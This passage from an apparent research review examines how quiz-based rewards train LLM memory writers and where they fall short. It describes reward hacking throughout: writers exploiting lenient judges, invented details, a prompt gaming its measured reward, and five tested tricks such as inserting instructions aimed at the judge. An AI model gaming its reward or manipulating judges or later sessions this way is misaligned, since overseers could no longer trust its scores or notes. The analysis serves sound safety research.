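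The writer can also adapt to the quiz in ways that make its notes worse. One model wrote all the questions under the same instructions, so the writer can learn what kinds of questions that model tends to produce. The judge is also lenient, because it is instructed to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the prepared one. Notes that lead to vague, catch-all answers could therefore score well, much as Memory-R1's answering model learned to be long-winded when a lenient judge scored it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes a more extreme case from outside memory research, in which a prompt scored 0.90 on the measured reward and 0.38 on the true one, though the researchers had suggested cheating to the optimizer.

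Invented details are a more likely problem. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user describes a new way of making coffee, with 18 grams of beans, water at 92°C, a 30-second bloom and a slow pour. The version trained only by imitation overwrites the user's old French press method. The quiz-trained version improves on this by keeping both methods, but it also records a medium-fine grind and a circular pour, neither of which the user mentioned. Five questions will rarely expose an addition like that. Shen and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking, based on rewards that rose steadily while the length of the notes stayed stable. Harmless-looking inventions would not change either trend.

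### Three systems that look further ahead

Other systems from 2026 combine quick tests of this kind with more evidence about what happens afterwards.

| System | What determines the reward for a note | When the last evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| MemBuilder | Quiz on its session | End of the session |
| Hindsight Memory-PRM | Exam, plus credit for each entry's part in the answers | End of the session |
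| Hy-Memory | Questions about its own passage and about several passages together | Up to four passages later |
| HiMPO | Final result of the task, plus credit for each memory update | End of the task |

*Hy-Memory* divides conversations into passages of about ten turns and trains on up to five at a time, sometimes across a session boundary. After the writer has processed them all, a frozen model answers questions from the resulting memory. Some questions test whether the facts in each passage are still recoverable. Others are traps about material that should not be there, such as an assistant's generic encouragement, and the correct answer is that the memory contains no such thing. A third group needs evidence from several passages, and a judge credits each passage for the evidence that the answer recovered. The score for a passage is

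(its own questions and traps) + 2 × (its share of the later answers) − 0.3 × (penalty for growth).

As *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* explains, credit stops at the end of the five passages. The "later answers" are also answers to prepared questions, not the results of later work. A note can still receive a little credit by influencing the writer, for example by leading the writer to preserve it while processing the next passage.

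A developer could use similar traps to discourage notes about gaming the tests, by asking what the memory contains about how to pass them without solving the problem and accepting only "nothing" as an answer. *Hy-Memory*'s own traps don't do this, and they are rarest in the coding version, where they would be most useful. That version has 178 traps and 14,348 ordinary questions about its passages.

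*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives credit to individual entries. At the end of each session, a frozen model takes an exam and cites the entries it used. An entry earns 0.3 if the model retrieved it for a question it answered correctly, and 0.6 if the model also cited it. The trainer then deletes the cited entry and asks the question again. If the answer becomes wrong, the entry earns 1. If the model had answered wrongly and now answers correctly, the entry earns −1 for being misleading. Because this credit is counterfactual, it still rewards influence over the model that takes the exam. The full reward also includes the exam score, a penalty for missed facts, and an estimate by a second model, the critic, of how useful each operation will be.

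HiMPO lets the most reward flow through what the agent writes. Yan and colleagues train every word, including the agent's memory, on the final result of the task. They also give credit to memory updates that make the correct answer more probable. A second calculation, the hindsight gate, measures how probable the update would have been if the model had already known the answer, compared with updates from other attempts. The credit counts for more when the two calculations agree and less when they don't.

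One of HiMPO's stabilizing rules would be risky with a flawed scorer. If the task succeeds, the trainer discards any negative credit for individual memory updates. If a run succeeded by gaming the tests, the rule would remove the only signal that might have counted against the note. This risk matters less in HiMPO itself, which requires an exact match with a reference answer and keeps its memory only for a single task.

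### The price of ignoring later use

Removing the credit for individual entries from Hindsight Memory-PRM lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 77.5 to 69.4 percent. It would be natural to read this drop of 8.1 points as the price of ignoring later use, but the exam score remained part of the reward in both versions. The drop measures what the trainer loses by not knowing *which* entries helped. Other comparisons point the same way:

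| Training | LoCoMo (%) | LongMemEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Imitation, then exam score only | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| With the critic and credit for retrieval and citation | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| The same, with deletion tests | 77.5 | 79.0 |

All the rewards in this table come from exams at the end of a session, so more precise credit can bring large gains even without rewards from later sessions. One reason may be that few memory entries affect accuracy. In a test on part of one conversation, the model never retrieved 74.6 percent of the entries. Deleting these lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while deleting the 7.2 percent that the model had cited lowered it by 12.4 points.

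The exams normally mix generated questions with some of the benchmark's own training questions, which resemble those in the final test. When Jia and colleagues used only generated questions, accuracy was 76.9 percent instead of 77.5, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Generated questions therefore seem to be a good substitute for the benchmark's own, at least when both concern facts from a conversation.

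Questions about a note's own session are a worse substitute for later questions when the later ones differ in kind. A writer trained on LoCoMo scored 58.4 percent on LongMemEval, which also asks what the assistant said and what a fact was before it changed. New storage instructions raised this to 71.2 percent without retraining. A writer trained on LongMemEval with the same instructions reached 79.0 percent, though it had also trained for about eleven times as many steps. MemBuilder, which was trained with questions about each session, improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so a writer doesn't always specialize this narrowly.

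The remaining results don't establish how much performance is lost without reward from later sessions. Jia and colleagues also ran MemBuilder's memory with their own reader on LongMemEval and got 66.0 percent, 13 points below their own system, but the two systems store and retrieve information differently. The larger HiMPO model answered 49.8 percent of questions exactly right, and 43.1 percent without the separate credit for memory, but both versions trained on the final result. *Hy-Memory* reports an average of 55.49 percent across four memory frameworks, against 54.62 percent for Claude Opus 5, but leaves all comparisons between reward components to future work. None of the groups trained the same writer with and without reward from real later sessions, and even MGPO's short-sighted variant counted gains from later rewrites.

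### Tests for manipulation

Jia and colleagues tested five ways of manipulating their exam. They copied exam questions into entries, told the reader to cite an entry, supplied ready-made answers, made entries very long, and inserted instructions meant for the judge. All five versions scored 3.1 to 9.4 points below an unmanipulated one. The inserted instructions fail partly because the judge receives only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the memory. MemBuilder and *Hy-Memory* limit their judges' input in the same way.

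This is reassuring about those five tricks, but less so about others a model might discover during training. The tests also covered only notes aimed at the exam. None of the four groups tested whether its writer would leave notes that manipulate later sessions or users. Their rewards, except perhaps HiMPO's, give a writer little reason to learn this, but a model might bring the habit from earlier training. A quiz on the facts would penalize it only if the notes also reduced the number of correct answers.

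### What a quiz on the facts leaves out

MemBuilder instructs its question writer to ask only about concrete, verifiable facts, not opinions or abstract relationships. The question writer must also write as the user, with "I" and "my", so its questions can cover little of what the assistant has learned about its own work.

Suppose three attempted fixes fail in session 1, and the assistant concludes that the bug must be in a different module. The transcript may contain every failed attempt without stating that lesson, so the question writer has no answer to check. If a note with the lesson scores 0.50 on the quiz and 0.49 after the penalty, the note writer learns to leave the lesson out, even if including it would raise the real value of session 2 to 0.80.

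Plans are different, because a quiz can easily check whether a memory contains one, but it doesn't check whether a later session will act on the plan at the right moment. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to share slides. A later discussion of revisions may bring the request to mind before the slides are ready to send. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out postponed tasks at the right moment during a simulated week while busy with something else. The best agent scored only 65.1 percent F1. A note that states when to act and how to recognize that moment might help a good deal, but it scores no higher on a quiz than a note that only mentions the task.

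The benchmarks used to evaluate MemBuilder have the same blind spot because they also consist of questions about past conversations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoryArena* that agents with nearly perfect scores on tests such as LoCoMo did poorly when they had to use their memory in later tasks. In one kind of task, an agent buys a television in one session and has to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. A quiz could easily cover the television's size, so some of these failures may come from how agents use their notes rather than what the notes contain.

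Warnings are the hardest case. A note that a certain script deletes the backups is valuable only if someone is going to run the script again. The question writer can ask about the warning, but has no reason to favor it over the other facts in the session. A developer could tell the question writer to focus on what later sessions are most likely to need, but that requires predicting those needs, which is also what makes approval difficult.
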